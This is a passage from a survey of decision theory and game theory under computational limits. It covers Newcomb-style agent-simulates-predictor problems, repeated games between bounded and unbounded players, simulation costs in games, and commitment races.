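Taylor's version replaces PA with PA+Π1, which adds every true Π1 statement as an axiom. No program can list these axioms, and the system amounts to PA with a halting oracle. To find out what PA+Π1 proves, a party needs a second-level oracle, which answers questions about machines that have a halting oracle.

The lemma also holds for any statement that combines Π1 statements using "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that such a statement is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves it. One direction again follows from soundness, which ZFC can also prove for PA+Π1. For the other direction, each true Π1 statement in the combination is an axiom of PA+Π1, and each false one has a counterexample that PA can verify. PA+Π1 therefore proves the true parts and refutes the false ones, so it proves the combination if the combination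 is true.

Suppose the agent has a halting oracle for ZFC. Its action depends only on whether ZFC proves certain statements, and "ZFC doesn't prove this" is a Π1 statement, so "A = 1" is a Boolean combination of Π1 statements. The earlier proofs therefore work with almost no changes. An agent with ZFC and the halting oracle one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 from a predictor with PA+Π1 and the second-level oracle. If the two swap theories and oracles, the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000.

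This version also weakens the excuse for two-boxing. The consistency of ZFC is a Π1 statement, so if ZFC is consistent, the losing agent takes both boxes despite having that fact among its axioms.

The loss can therefore occur without a finite limit. It might still depend on the parties having unequal power, since the agent's oracle is one level above the predictor's. We can test this by giving both parties ZFC and an ordinary halting oracle. As before, the predictor fills the box only if ZFC proves that A = 1.

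Suppose the box is full. Then ZFC proves that A = 1. Whenever ZFC proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement has a proof. It therefore proves that the box is full, and hence that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent looks for that payoff first, so it takes both boxes, which makes A = 1 false. (If the agent instead acted on a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, ZFC would again have proved something false.) So if ZFC proves only true things about these programs, the box is empty, and the agent gets at most $1,000.

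The agent loses whenever its proof system can confirm a prediction of one-boxing before it acts. This can happen even if the agent and predictor are equally powerful, or if every finite limit is removed. The successful agents avoid it because the predictor is more powerful than they are. The predictor's proof is too long for LaVictoire's agent to reproduce, and in Taylor's version, ZFC can't settle what the second-level oracle will report.

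Changing what the agent looks for can also help. One reader suggested that the predictor should look only for proofs of one-boxing, by analogy with FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The reply was that an agent comparing proved payoffs would still two-box, so the agent's search would have to be one-sided too. Suppose the agent one-boxes if it finds a proof that the box is full, and otherwise two-boxes. Let Q be the statement "the agent one-boxes and the box is full". If Q is provable, both parties find the proofs they are looking for, and Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable, so the agent gets $1,000,000. Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result for two FairBots with large finite limits.

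Löb's theorem helps the agent here, although it led to the wrong choice in the $5 and $10 example. However, the same rule would make the agent leave $1,000 behind even if the box were full only because of a digit of pi.

### A predictor that runs the agent for a fixed time

In the related limited predictor problem, the predictor's finite running time is enough to cause trouble. The predictor runs the agent for T steps and fills the opaque box if the agent has one-boxed by then. If the agent hasn't finished, the predictor assumes that it will two-box. The agent therefore has to one-box within T steps for the box to be filled.

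This is easy with a halting oracle, provided that the predictor can reproduce the oracle's answers when it runs the agent. The agent uses the oracle for all the hard questions, so its own running time is short and provably bounded. If T exceeds that bound, the agent uses the oracle to confirm that the predictor will predict correctly, and then one-boxes.

Without an oracle, the agent has to find the proof itself, and for most values of T it can't do so in time. Suppose T is a random number of 1,000 binary digits, with no description shorter than the digits themselves. The predictor's program has to contain T, so it is at least about 1,000 bits long. A proof about what the predictor does has to quote the program, so it is at least as long. An agent that tries all proofs in order of length must go through roughly 2^1,000 candidates to reach one that long. Since T is no larger than 2^1,000,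 the agent finds its proof only after the predictor has stopped observing it. A larger random T doesn't help, because the proof gets longer along with it.

If T is huge but has a short description, the agent can succeed by treating its running time as something it chooses along with its action. It looks for proofs about what happens if it returns a certain action within a certain time, and it knows how much time will have passed when it finishes the proofs of length L. If that time is doubly exponential in L, the agent can handle any T that the predictor's program defines compactly with three or more exponentials.

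In the limited predictor problem, the agent loses because it can't compute fast enough, so removing the limit on its search solves the problem. Agent-simulates-predictor looks much like this problem, but its agent still loses with an unlimited search.

### The diagonal step against proofs of one's own action

The agents considered so far avoid acting on spurious proofs because they look for high payoffs first. Nesov's diagonal step protects agents that don't search in this order. He first applied it to an agent's proofs about its own action in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and then to the weak predictor.

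*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes the version with unlimited search. The agent begins by "playing chicken with the universe". It asks the oracle whether its proof system proves, for any action, that the agent won't take that action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately. Otherwise, it finds a payoff that provably follows from each action and takes the action with the highest one. The code of Newcomb's problem is enough to prove that one-boxing gives $1,000,000 and two-boxing gives $1,000. If the system also proved that one-boxing gives $0, it would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would then one-box at once, and the system would be inconsistent. So a consistent system contains no such spurious proof.

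An agent without an oracle can't rule out every proof about its own action. If it is a program that finishes, a proof of what it does certainly exists, and the most it can hope for is to decide before finding that proof. Nesov's finite version uses three numbers:

- L is the length of the genuine proofs that one-boxing gives $1,000,000 and two-boxing gives $1,000.
- N is the number of steps that the search needs to cover all proofs up to length L. The agent will have found both genuine proofs by then, so it can decide by then.
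- M is a larger number of steps, enough to cover proofs slightly longer than 2L.

In the diagonal step with threshold N, the agent runs its proof search for N steps, and if it finds a proof of what it will or won't do, it does the opposite. If the proof system is sound, it never finds such a proof, because the proved statement would be false. The agent therefore can't predict its decision before making it.

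Raising the threshold to M also rules out spurious proofs. Suppose the search found a proof within N steps that one-boxing gives $0. That proof and the genuine one each have length at most L, so combining them gives a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent doesn't one-box. The search finds this proof within M steps, and the agent responds by one-boxing, which makes the proved statement false. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so the search finds no spurious proof in the first N steps, and the agent one-boxes because of the genuine payoffs.

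Nesov notes that the method requires knowing L. It also takes a lot of computation, because doubling the length of the proofs roughly squares the number of candidates to check. If N is a billion steps, M is around a billion billion.

### The diagonal step against the prediction

In agent-simulates-predictor, Nesov's early-deciding agent applies the diagonal step to proofs of the prediction, and two-boxes if it proves within M steps that the box is full, where M is now a new and much smaller limit. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will one-box, and both proof systems are sound. Then the agent can't find a proof that the box is full, because such a proof would make it two-box, while a full box would mean that it one-boxes.

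This rule prevents the agent from proving outright that the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor expects one-boxing, and this conditional is enough to show that one-boxing is the better choice. Nesov makes the same distinction for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player benefits if "I cooperate" is unprovable but "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates" is provable.

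One reader objected that if the predictor expects one-boxing, the agent can prove this by simulating the predictor. The proof would be about as long as the predictor's running time, so an agent that checks every proof up to that length would find it. The reader couldn't see how the diagonal step would prevent this, unless it stopped the predictor from expecting one-boxing. Nesov replied that the agent decides as soon as it has proved the conditional statement, before it reaches the proof about the predictor.

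This works only if the agent finds a proof of the conditional statement within M steps, simulating the predictor takes more than M steps, and the predictor can follow the agent for M steps within its own limit. (Abram Demski later gave a version with three time limits.) Such an agent resembles LaVictoire's successful agent, since it uses a short search and its predictor can run a longer one. But the limit is built into LaVictoire's agent, while Nesov's agent would have to limit itself, and Nesov didn't prove that his agent and the predictor would both reach the right answer.

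### Mennen's approach

Alex Mennen's agent has a logical uncertainty engine, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and it compares actions by their expected payoffs given that it takes them. Even if the agent can't prove that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent, it can consider them probably consistent and so expect the prediction to be right. The hope is that it will then one-box.

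A commenter doubted that it always would. If the agent is nearly certain that it one-boxes, then two-boxing would be very surprising, and the agent could explain it by supposing that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent after all. A predictor with inconsistent axioms can prove anything, so it might have filled the box for an agent that two-boxes. Two-boxing would then look like a way to get $1,001,000.

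Some invented numbers show when this happens. Suppose the agent gives a 1% chance to the axioms being inconsistent, and the box would be full in that case. Let p be the probability that the axioms are inconsistent given that the agent two-boxes. If the predictor is otherwise right, two-boxing has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which exceeds $1,000,000 when p is above 0.999. If the agent thinks it would two-box one time in a hundred with inconsistent axioms, p is that high only when the agent is almost certain it would one-box with consistent axioms, giving itself less than about a one in ten million chance of two-boxing. An agent less certain of this one-boxes.

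This resembles the case of the agent that assumes cosmic rays have damaged it when it considers an unlikely action, except that here the strange explanation makes the worse action look better. Mennen replied that he had no proof that his algorithm avoids the problem, which he had mentioned in his write-up but now considered more serious. The algorithm seemed to behave reasonably only if the agent didn't trust itself too much. He expected this to have terrible consequences when an agent makes a series of decisions, because it must then rely on its own later choices. He wanted to replace the conditional expected payoffs with something closer to a real counterfactual, but he had no coherent way to specify one.

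## Games in which the weaker player takes the larger share

In bargaining, the weaker party has a stake in the outcome, unlike the predictor in agent-simulates-predictor. The weaker party can use the stronger party's ability to predict it to get the larger share.

### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that Slepnev devised. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10 without communicating. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

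Suppose one player is a program that can simulate the other, who is a human. The human can't simulate the program but knows what it can do, and can reason as follows:

1. The program will know the human's number before it writes its own.
2. If the human writes h, the most that the program can get is 10 − h, so that is what it will write.
3. The human will therefore receive whatever number the human writes, and 9 is better than 5.

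The program runs its simulation and finds that the human writes 9. It can write 1 and get $1, or write more and get nothing, so it writes 1. The human stops at 9 because if the human wrote 10, the program would get nothing whatever it wrote, and so would have no reason to write a low number.

Any two numbers that add up to exactly 10 form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing only their own number. The rules don't favour 9 and 1 over 5 and 5. The program's ability to simulate leads to an uneven split in which the program gets the smaller share.

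If neither player can simulate the other, writing 9 is reckless because both players get nothing if they both do it. A human who could be sure of $5 by writing 5 should write 9 only if the chance that the other player gives way is above 5/9, or about 56%. If both players try to simulate each other, neither simulation finishes. If only the human can simulate, the human gets $1. The uneven split therefore comes from the difference in the players' computational limits, and it disappears when those limits are equal.

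The program could instead write 10 − h when the human writes 5 or less, and 10 otherwise. A human who knows this rule does best by writing 5. A harsher program could write 10 − h only when the human writes 1, and collect $9. But a human who doesn't know or believe the rule may still write 9. The program then has to write 10 to carry out its threat, even though it calculates that writing 1 would earn it a dollar. It faces the same difficulty as the agent that has to leave $1,000 behind after computing that the opaque box is full.

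### Playing against a finite automaton

A similar problem arises in repeated games. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies two players who repeat the same game forever. One can use any strategy, while the other must use a connected finite automaton.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. The machine has no memory apart from its current state. It is connected if the opponent's moves can take it from any state to any other. A connected automaton can punish its opponent, but the opponent can always end the punishment, because some sequence of moves returns the automaton to its earlier state.

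Each player's payoff is the long-run average over all rounds, so losses in the first million rounds don't matter. This lets the unlimited player experiment. It could start by assuming that the automaton has at most n states and listing every such automaton in every state it might currently be in. If two candidates on the list would respond differently to some sequence of moves, the player tries that sequence and crosses off any candidate whose response differs from the automaton's. The list is finite, so eventually the remaining candidates all behave alike. The player works out the best cycle of moves against them and repeats it for a long time, then raises n and starts again in case the automaton is larger. If the periods of repetition grow fast enough, the share of rounds spent on experiments approaches zero.

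Such a strategy is dominant because no other strategy does better against any connected automaton. It also makes the unlimited player predictable. The weaker player knows that its opponent will end up playing the best response to any automaton, so it can pick one whose best response benefits the weaker player, a tactic Gilboa and Samet call blackmail.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives an example. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the weaker player uses this automaton with three states:

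| State | Automaton's move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Defect | Share | Demand |
| Share | Cooperate | Demand | Punish |
| Punish | Defect | Demand | Punish |

Every state leads to every other, so the automaton is connected. Once the unlimited player has learned how it works, it can compare the cycles available to it:

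| What the unlimited player does | Its average payoff | The automaton's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 | (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 |
| Cooperates, except in the Share state | (0 + 4 + 0)/3 ≈ 1.33 | (4 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.67 |

All other patterns of play combine these cycles, so none has an average above 1.5. The unlimited player cooperates in every round, even though the automaton defects in half of them. The automaton averages 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from full cooperation.

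A larger automaton can take a little more. It only has to give its opponent an average payoff slightly above 1, which is what defecting forever yields, so it needs to cooperate in just over a third of the rounds. Its own average then approaches 3⅔.

The unlimited player's reasoning resembles the argument for two-boxing. The player treats the automaton as fixed and finds the best reply to it, which is the right choice whichever automaton it faces. But the weaker player picked this automaton because the opponent reasons that way. The resource bound applies only to the automaton that carries out the strategy, so whoever picks it can think for as long as they like about which one will yield the largest payoff.

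When both players have limited computation, both can do better. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, unlimited players reason backward from the last round and defect in every round. The same reasoning undermines one-boxing in a series of agent-simulates-predictor problems. If both players have to use automata too small to count the rounds, they can cooperate in equilibrium.

### Zero-sum games

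Gilboa and Samet found the opposite result for repeated zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The unlimited player can push the long-run average payoff of any finite automaton, connected or not, down to the automaton's security level, which is the most it can guarantee itself.

The stronger player needs a very large advantage to exploit the weaker one. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) considered zero-sum games in which both players use automata. As both automata grow, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, so the player with the larger automaton gains nothing from its size in the limit. This holds even if the size of one automaton is a polynomial function of the other's, such as its square or cube.

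### Grudges, and the cost of learning

Gilboa and Samet's unlimited player can experiment safely only because the automaton is connected. Fortnow and Whang dropped this condition in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. An automaton may then be vengeful, which means it punishes some early move forever. One automaton might defect forever after its opponent's first defection, and another might defect forever if its opponent cooperates in the first round. No opening move is safe against both, so the unlimited player no longer has a dominant strategy.

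Fortnow and Whang allow a grace period. They compare a strategy only with strategies that make the same moves during some finite number of opening rounds, so mistakes made while learning don't count against it. They prove that, by this weaker standard, some computable strategy does as well as possible against every finite automaton. The strategy first steers the automaton into a group of connected states that the automaton can't leave, and then proceeds as Gilboa and Samet's player does.

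But learning can take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until its opponent has played a particular sequence of moves, such as cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect. It then cooperates as long as the opponent defects, which gives the opponent 4 per round. If the opponent cooperates, the automaton goes back to defecting until the opponent repeats the sequence.

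An automaton with n states can have a combination of n − 1 moves, so there are 2^(n−1) possible combinations. Whatever the opponent does, at least one combination will not appear in its first 2^(n−1) moves, and the opponent gets at most 1 per round until it plays the right one. A lock with 21 states can keep the opponent to that payoff for more than a million rounds, and one with 51 states for more than a million billion. Gilboa and Samet's learning method takes an exponential number of rounds, and because of such locks, no method can avoid this in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

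Counting rounds matters because a time limit per round is easy to evade. Fortnow and Whang allow a polynomial-time strategy more time per round as the game goes on. Such a strategy can make simple moves for exponentially many rounds, until the limit is large enough for an exponential computation.

A weak player that wants to blackmail someone should use a strategy that is easy to learn, because its demand works only once the other player has found out what happens if it complies and if it refuses. An opponent with unlimited computation can learn the three-state automaton above in a few rounds, so the weaker player soon starts getting what it demands.

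### An opponent that no program can answer well

Fortnow and Whang show that Gilboa and Samet's result fails when the weaker player can use any polynomial-time strategy. They construct a polynomial-time opponent for the Prisoner's Dilemma against which a perfect strategy averages 4 per round, while every computable strategy averages at most 2.5.

The opponent plays in phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones together. It has a list of all programs and sets aside infinitely many test rounds for each. Long after a test round, it runs the program being tested for a certain number of steps to see whether the program would have made the player's actual move in that round. If so, the opponent defects for the whole of the current phase. The time allowed per round grows as the game goes on, so by the time the opponent runs the check, it has enough time to do so.

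Every computable strategy is a program on the list. For each of its test rounds, the opponent eventually runs that program for exactly as many steps as the program needs, finds a match, and defects for a phase. Even if the player earned 4 in every earlier round, the phase lowers its average to about (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. This happens repeatedly, so the average never stays above 2.5.

To escape punishment, a player must move differently from the tested program in every test round, for every program on the list. This means diagonalizing against all programs, which requires knowing which of them halt. A player with a halting oracle can do this, but no program can. Because test rounds are rare, the oracle player's average payoff is 4.

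The player therefore no longer loses if an oracle lifts the limit on what it can compute. But if the opponent can consult the same oracle, it can test strategies that use the oracle, and the player loses as before. Self-reference causes the loss here, although the opponent is a weak machine.

Fortnow and Whang also construct a polynomial-time opponent against which no best strategy exists, computable or not. The reward grows the longer a player waits to collect it, but a player who waits forever gets nothing. Any player who collects the reward could therefore have done better by waiting slightly longer.

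### Why Matching Pennies is different

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to the second if they don't. Fortnow and Whang show that a strong first player can do well much more easily in this game.

The player has a polynomial-time strategy against any finite automaton, and it needs only a polynomial number of rounds. The player repeats a fixed sequence of moves and uses the responses to guess the automaton's current state. If the player loses a round after guessing, the guess was wrong, and the player lengthens the sequence to distinguish the guessed state from the actual one. An automaton with n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states, so the player needs at most that many corrections. Eventually the player finds a cycle of winning moves and repeats it forever.

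Polynomial-time opponents are no harder to beat in principle. The player goes through a list of all polynomial-time strategies, assuming its opponent uses the first until the player loses a round, then the second, and so on. After finitely many losses, the player has reached either the opponent's strategy or a different one that matches the opponent's every remaining move.

A weaker player can gain from being predictable when it has something to offer or withhold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's best available payoff is 4 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other player defects, so the other player can reward or punish earlier moves. The number game has the same feature, since a human who writes 9 leaves at most $1 and one who writes 1 leaves up to $9. In Matching Pennies, the first player's best available payoff is 1 whether the second player shows heads or tails, so the weaker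 player has nothing to offer and only loses money by being predictable.

Randomness gives the weaker player some protection even in Matching Pennies. Fortnow and Whang describe a coin-flipping automaton against which the first player can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach 1.

### Paying to simulate

The stronger player in these examples pays nothing to learn what its opponent will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay a fixed price to find out exactly what the other will do. The other player doesn't learn whether the first has paid.

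In the main example, simulation helps both players. Alice is thinking of handing $100,000 to an AI assistant made by the company Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her savings and Bobble gets $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she keeps her money.

Suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the code of Bobble's assistant in advance. This creates an equilibrium in which the assistant defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Trusting blindly is worth 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 to her, and simulating is worth 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, also $16,250. Bobble can expect $25,000. Lowering the price of simulation makes Bobble defect less often but doesn't make Alice simulate more often.

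Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation has this effect whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. It also never hurts the simulator in a zero-sum game. In other games, it can hurt the simulator, or both players. Here is one that hurts the simulator, with the simulator's payoff first in each cell:

| | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
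|---|---|---|
| Simulator goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better by going left whatever the simulator does. The simulator therefore goes down and gets 2, while the other player gets 1. If the simulator first simulates the other player and then makes its best reply, going left still gives the other player 1, but going right gives it 2. So the other player goes right, and the simulator gets 1.

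When simulation is free, this equilibrium is possible, but the original one also remains. If someone pays the simulator to simulate, it always does, and the original equilibrium disappears. The simulator can therefore end up worse off even though simulation is voluntary and earns it a fee.

The simulator can still get the smaller share when looking carries a small penalty. If the penalty is 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator looks half the time and otherwise plays up, while the other player plays left 5% of the time. The simulator gets 0.95 on average and the other player gets 2.

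In Battle of the Sexes, simulation can hurt or help the simulator. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one would rather go to a concert and the other to a play. The game has three equilibria. In one they both go to the concert, and in another they both go to the play. In the third, both choose at random, so they often miss each other, and each does worse than in either of the others. If one person always simulates the other, the only equilibrium left is the one the simulated person prefers. Simulation therefore hurts a simulator who would otherwise have got their way, but helps if both would otherwise have chosen at random.

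Easy simulation can leave both players worse off, as in a game about a shared business. One player proposes a joint project that will earn each of them 100. If the second player accepts, their profit goes into an account protected by a four-letter password, which the first player can then try to guess. A correct guess gives the first player 200 and the second −10, but a wrong guess sends the first player to jail, with a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worthwhile, so the project goes ahead. If simulation is easy, however, the first player can use it to find the password and steal the money. The second player foresees this and refuses the project, so both get nothing. Both would therefore prefer simulation to be impractical.

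Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which the players reach a deal only if simulation has an intermediate cost. Either player can walk away, and the bargain is unfair to one of them if simulation is too expensive to use and to the other if it is free and always happens.

These results assume that a simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns and never carries out a threat that would lower its own payoff. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely the results apply. It is also why the simulator in the table loses. If the simulator could convince the other player that it would go down whatever the other player did, the other player would go left, and the simulator would get 2 again.

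### When the simulated player can randomise

A perfect simulation reveals even the result of a random choice. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the simulation reveals only the probabilities. That limit would save the project with the password, since learning that someone picks letters at random doesn't help a thief.

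In a trust game, one player's ability to claim the whole gain can make cooperation impossible. Suppose Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000, and each side makes $20,000 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Bob takes the $100,000. If Alice pays to inspect the robot and finds that it cooperates 99% of the time, she will still trust it, so Bob has no reason to send one that always cooperates. He can lower the figure to 100/120, or about 83%, where Alice's expected profit from trusting the robot is zero. But then she can't recover the cost of the inspection, so she doesn't inspect. Without an inspection, Bob's robot will defect, so Alice refuses to lend and neither side gains anything. The same problem arises in every game where the robot sees Alice's move before acting.

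Alice does better if she can trust the robot partially. Suppose she has a safer way to lend, which pays each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. Once the robot's rate of cooperation falls below about 88%, she prefers this option, which pays Bob less, so Bob lowers the rate no further. At that rate, trusting the robot fully is worth about $5,900 to Alice, before the cost of inspection, and about $29,400 to Bob. When inspection is cheap enough, both profit from an equilibrium that uses such robots, though Bob still gains more.

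Repeated tests could catch a robot that defects occasionally. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a simulator that can test an agent several times before dealing with it for real. The agent doesn't know whether it is in a test, and the game ends if it behaves badly in one. A robot that cooperates five times in six would pass ten tests in a row only about 16% of the time.

### Weakness and commitment

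In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explains why it can help to be unable to give way. He describes a buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. If the seller knows about the bet, the seller must accept that price or lose the sale. The buyer is as capable as before, except that he has given up an option.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a result for two-player games in which one player can commit to a strategy before the other responds. The player who commits does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both choose at once. This is guaranteed only if the player can commit to choosing moves with set probabilities. Committing to a single move can do much worse. For example, an automaton that always shows heads in Matching Pennies loses every round to an opponent who responds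 to its strategy.

We can separate weakness from commitment by changing the number game. Suppose the human is as powerful as the program, but hands in a 9 before computing anything. The program still does best by writing 1, so the human loses nothing by being powerful. Now suppose the human is weak, but the program writes 5 without considering the human's choice. The human gains nothing from being weak, and gets nothing by writing 9. The advantage comes from being known to be unable to change one's number in response to the other player's, when the other player can and will respond.

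Weakness is still useful as evidence that a player won't adjust its choice. A human doesn't need to prove that they haven't simulated the program, because everyone knows that they can't. A powerful player needs some other evidence, and its opponent may not believe it. Gilboa and Samet's automaton has a similar advantage to the human's, because it can only follow its states. An unlimited player could announce that it would play like the same automaton, but its opponent might refuse to give up the larger share and wait to see whether it changed its mind.

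Schelling also observed that a threat has to reach its victim, since someone who can't receive it has no reason to give in. In the number game, the program learns of the human's demand through its own simulation. It would do better not to run the simulation if the human knew it wouldn't and therefore wrote a smaller number.

A player who has information may find it hard to promise not to use it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game with an attacker, a defender, and an AI system that tries to help the defender. The AI system knows something about the defender and can prove it publicly. The defender would do best on average if the system always stayed silent, but after seeing the facts, the system sometimes has a reason to speak. If it speaks in one situation, its silence reveals that the other situation holds, and the defender ends up worse off than with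 no helper. The harm disappears if the system can commit to silence beforehand.

The program in the number game could likewise protect itself by committing in advance, either to ignore the simulation or to write a high number whatever the result. This works only if the human learns of the commitment before writing 9, so each player has a reason to commit first.

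## Racing to commit before thinking

In the number game, only the human gained by fixing a demand early, because only the program could foresee the other player's choice. When each player can predict the other's choice, both have a reason to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo named this situation in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), although people had been thinking about it since 2009.

Kokotajlo considers players who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. One of his examples is Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. If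 both drivers do this at once, they crash.

A player who rushes to commit has little time to consider whether the commitment is a good one. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks us to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to any threat she liked.

### A race in ten steps

Suppose two equally able players have $10 to divide and ten steps to think. At each step, each player either keeps thinking or commits irrevocably to demanding $9. Thinking about the division includes thinking about the other player, so a player who reaches a step knows what the other did at every earlier step.

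- If one player commits, the other finds out at the next step and can do no better than accept the remaining $1.
- If both commit at the same step, neither can know about the other's commitment in time. The demands add up to $18, and both players get nothing.
- If neither has committed by the end of the tenth step, they get $5 each.

If both players plan to commit at the tenth step, after as much thought as possible, they both get nothing. A player who expects this does better to commit at the ninth step, since the other will discover it and back down. But the other player can reason the same way and move to the eighth. Committing before the other player pays $9, committing at the same step pays nothing, and waiting longer pays $1. Both players therefore keep moving their plans earlier until they commit at the first step, before doing any thinking, and get nothing.

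A player who was certain of this outcome would wait and take the $1. A careful player therefore needs to estimate q, the probability that the other commits at the current step. At the tenth step, the expected payoffs are

commit: $9 × (1 − q)

wait: $5 × (1 − q) + $1 × q

Committing is better whenever q is below 80%. If both players reason alike, each commits with a probability of exactly 80%, which makes the two options equally good, and each can expect $1.80. A player at the ninth step can therefore expect only $1.80 from reaching the tenth, so $1.80 replaces the $5 in the calculation. Waiting is now less attractive, and the probability of committing rises. We can work back to the first step in this way:

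| Step | Chance that each player commits | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | $1.80 |
| 9 | 87.8% | $1.10 |
| 8 | 88.8% | $1.01 |
| 1 | 88.9% | $1.00 |

At the first step, both players commit 79% of the time and get nothing. Having more time to think makes them worse off, since with a single step they could each have expected $1.80. (There are also equilibria in which one player always commits at once and the other always waits, but nothing about two equal players determines which is which.)

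The players would benefit from a better estimate of q, but they can get one only by thinking about each other. A player who does so may discover that the other has made a commitment and have to give way. Kokotajlo compares the race to the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a pot of money grow. They do well if both wait, but each gains by ending the game just before the other would.

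### Why the order of thoughts matters

In Kokotajlo's sense, whether a player commits first depends on whether they chose before or after learning about the other's choice, not on when they acted. Someone who acts on Friday can commit first if a player who acted on Monday had already predicted the Friday choice and adjusted to it.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Martín Soto, 2024) discusses this kind of race. One reader doubted that it makes sense for deterministic agents, because an agent's calculation takes time but only reveals what its decision was always going to be, so neither agent decides first. Soto agreed, but replied that both agents are logically uncertain about what they will do while they are still reasoning. An agent may believe that the other will simulate it and make the best reply, which gives it a reason to be aggressive and to stop thinking early. If it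 considers the other's choice completely independent of its own, it has no reason to race.

Suppose we remove the limit, so that both players finish all their reasoning at once. They no longer start out knowing less than they will later, so they gain nothing by hurrying and the race disappears. They still have to divide the $10, though, so the conflict over shares remains. As in the number game, many different splits are equilibria, and even unlimited reasoning doesn't determine which one the players should choose.

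The two players in the example clash even though their limits are equal. Unequal limits could prevent the clash. If one player had an extra step before the other could begin, and both knew it, that player would use the step to commit and get $9. The other would find out and take $1.

### Whether updateless choice ends the race

An updateless player chooses the policy that looks best before learning some information, then sticks to it. In the ten-step example, such a player could decide at the start never to accept $1, whatever they later learn about the other player. Learning that the other player has made a commitment then can't weaken their position, so they seem to have no reason to avoid thinking.

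Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed an earlier relative of UDT, replied to Soto that an updateless agent reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Another reader concluded that updateless agents shouldn't end up in commitment races at all.

Soto accepts this description of updateless choice but not the conclusion. The agent still has to decide in advance which information its actions will depend on. If its actions depend on the other player's demand, that player can exploit the agent by demanding more, but if the agent ignores the demand, it can't avoid a clash with someone who refuses to give way. Which is better depends on the agent's prior, the beliefs it holds when it makes this decision.

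Suppose a player can count on $5 by proposing an equal split, but believes there is a 90% chance that the other player will accept $1. Under this prior, firmly demanding $9 has an expected value of $8.10. If two players both start with this belief, both will demand $9 and get nothing, even though neither has miscalculated. More thought might have corrected the belief, but it might also have revealed the other player's demand, so the players still have a reason to settle on a policy early, when their priors are poor. Soto gives the example of an agent that has thought about commitment races for only three seconds and doesn't know what it might be missing.

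Soto argues that an agent that learned everything first and then decided which information to use would lose the advantage of having committed, because its procedure for deciding would itself depend on all the information. If the procedure didn't depend on the information, the agent would be updateless.

A reader suggested a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its own computations but not on what it observes, so that thinking clearly would never put it at a disadvantage. Soto answered that the line between computation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents might not follow the same rule. The reader was willing to lose some value for a simpler theory. In the ten-step example, this agent would compute that the other player had committed, update on that result, and take $1.

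Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. More capable players can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

This doesn't mean a player should always give way. Soto compares a firm early demand to a risky bet, in which the player gains a lot if others back down and loses heavily if they don't. Players who adapt to others avoid the conflict, but they may lose most of their resources to those who exploit them. He leaves open which kind of player would last longer.

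### Revising a commitment when a new possibility comes to mind

An agent with limited computation may fail to think of a possibility, which is different from considering it unlikely. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) asks what an updateless agent should do if it thinks of such a possibility only after committing.

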